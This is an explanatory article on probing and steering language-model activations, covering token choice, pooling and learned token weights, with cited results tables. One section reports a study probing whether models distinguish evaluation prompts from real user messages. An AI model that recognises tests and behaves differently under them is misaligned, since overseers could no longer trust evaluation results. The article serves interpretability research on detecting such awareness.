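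Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The difference *d* is then (2, 1), but the direction that separates the classes best is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). Using this direction instead of *d* raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.94 if the data are normally distributed. But it points almost entirely along the second coordinate, so adding it to the model's activations would hardly change the first, where the class averages differ most.

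To compare directions, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until they all changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for *d*, but steering worked best with directions closer to *d*. The best probe direction for truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers 21 to 64 percent as much as *d* did, while the one for sentiment steered about as well as *d*.

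All these directions came from the last token. The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best changes it, even when both come from the same vectors, so poor steering does not necessarily mean that the researchers read the wrong token.

### Four tokens at the end of a prompt

The choice of token can still have a large effect on steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place.

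For each concept, the researchers asked the model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements. Half of the prompts began with an added instruction, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The researchers then used supervised learning to find a direction that distinguished the two halves. To steer the model, they added this direction at every token position in nearly every layer.

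Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers varied only which of the four tokens supplied the vectors for fitting the direction. The table shows the percentage of concepts they could steer successfully.

| Token used for fitting | Fears | Lovers of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
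|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

The success rate for steering fears is 10 percent at the closing marker and 75 percent two tokens earlier. A researcher who tried only the closing marker, as earlier work on these concepts had done, would have concluded that the model has almost no steerable directions for fears. All four tokens come after the whole request and can attend to it, so a lack of context can't explain the difference, and the model must do different things with the request at each token.

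The method in the last row can use a different token in each layer. Four tokens and 32 layers give 4³², or about 18 billion billion, combinations, which is far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore measured the attention from each of the four tokens to the added instruction. In each layer, they used the token with the highest total attention in any prompt.

The attention method raised average success to 78.2 percent, from 49.3 percent with the token used in earlier work. The opening marker alone reached 61.3 percent, and choosing the best single token for each group of concepts would give 73.5 percent. The attention method's advantage of about 5 points over that choice comes almost entirely from the experts, but finding the best token for each group requires many steering tests, while the attention method requires none.

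The researchers also used attention to improve the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes matters for "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly for "What color is the sky?", so labeling both prompts as equally fearful makes little sense. Replacing the label of 1 with the attention paid to the instruction raised success above 90 percent.

High attention is only a rough guide to where a concept is, since a token can attend strongly to a word but receive little information from it. The table compares only tokens at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show how well a direction fitted on an average would have worked.

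### A concept missing at the last token

The choice of token matters most when a probe finds nothing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models distinguish tests from real use. They took 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and averaged the differences between the last-token vectors to get a direction. They then used this direction to score the last tokens of 100 messages from real users and 100 prompts from an honesty test.

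In all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 in at least one layer. But in Nemotron, a model with 49 billion parameters, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then stayed near 0.5, so the researchers also averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens in each prompt. By that measure, the probe did separate tests from user messages in Nemotron's middle layers.

Probing only the last token could easily have suggested that Nemotron loses the distinction between test questions and user messages after its first few layers. The probe may work in those layers because a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself, and the two kinds of prompt may end with different words or punctuation. By the middle layers, the last token's vector may contain more about the upcoming reply and less about the kind of prompt. If the distinction has a different direction there, a probe fitted on 16 short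 prompt pairs could miss it even at the right token.

In some models, particularly the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers. This isn't evidence of absence either, because flipping the sign of a probe's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The probe's direction still separates the texts, but in the opposite way from the prompts used to fit it.

A high score could reflect differences in topic and style between user messages and honesty questions, rather than the model recognizing a test. Heidari and colleagues showed that random directions separate the two sets less well. This makes it unlikely that any direction would work, but the fitted direction could still reflect style.

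The probe's scores also hardly predicted which replies would mention a test. Their correlation with a language model's ratings of the replies never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in most models random directions did just as well. Reading the last token of the reply instead of the prompt didn't help. On the rating scale of 0 to 3, at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies got a zero, which left little for any probe to predict. Yet adding the direction for evaluation raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models where the researchers tried steering, so a direction can change a behavior even if it predicts that behavior poorly.

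### Probes that learn which tokens to weight

A fixed readout requires researchers to decide in advance where to look for a concept. A probe can learn this instead. If *h*ₜ is the vector at token *t*, one way is to give the token the weight

*a*ₜ = exp(*q*·*h*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*q*·*h*ₛ)

and score the text as Σₜ *a*ₜ (*w*·*h*ₜ). Training adjusts *q*, which sets the weights, together with *w*, which detects the concept. If *q* is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is mean pooling. If *q* strongly favors one vector, the probe reads almost nothing else. This is a single attention head with a fixed query.

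Learned weights can prevent dilution. In the example of a 300-token review with a complaint in 3 tokens, the mean gives those 3 tokens 1 percent of the total weight. With learned weights, if *q*·*h*ₜ is 6 for each of them and 0 for the other tokens, their combined weight is 3e⁶/(3e⁶ + 297), or about 80 percent.

Among the simpler methods in PoolBench, weighting tokens by the attention they receive gave an average AUROC of 0.7702, almost the same as the plain mean. Selecting the ten attention heads that best detected each concept gave 0.7727, but this method learns which heads to read rather than which tokens. A method that gives common words less weight scored only 0.6057. It was designed to compare the meanings of sentences, and Agarwal thinks it removes signals that matter for style.

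More flexible weights also make it easier for a probe to learn something irrelevant. If most toxic examples in the training data end with a username, *q* can learn to pick out usernames. Testing on texts from a different source can reveal this. The weights show which tokens the probe relies on, but only an intervention such as activation patching can show which tokens the model uses.

### What a report of a probe result must state

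To interpret a probe result, a reader needs to know:

- which layer the researchers read, and whether they chose it with the same readout and data that they report
- which token or average they used to fit the direction, and which they used to score new texts
- how they calculated the direction
- how long the texts were, what they ended with, and whether near-identical pairs stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data
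- for steering, the positions and layers where they added the direction, its strength, and its effect on unrelated text

A claim that a concept is absent needs more evidence, because it covers every place where the concept could be. The researchers should fit separate probes at several tokens and layers and on an average over tokens, and show that the same procedure can detect a concept known to be present. Without those checks, the Nemotron result shows only that, after the earliest layers, a direction fitted at the last token of 16 prompt pairs did not separate these tests from these user messages at their last tokens.
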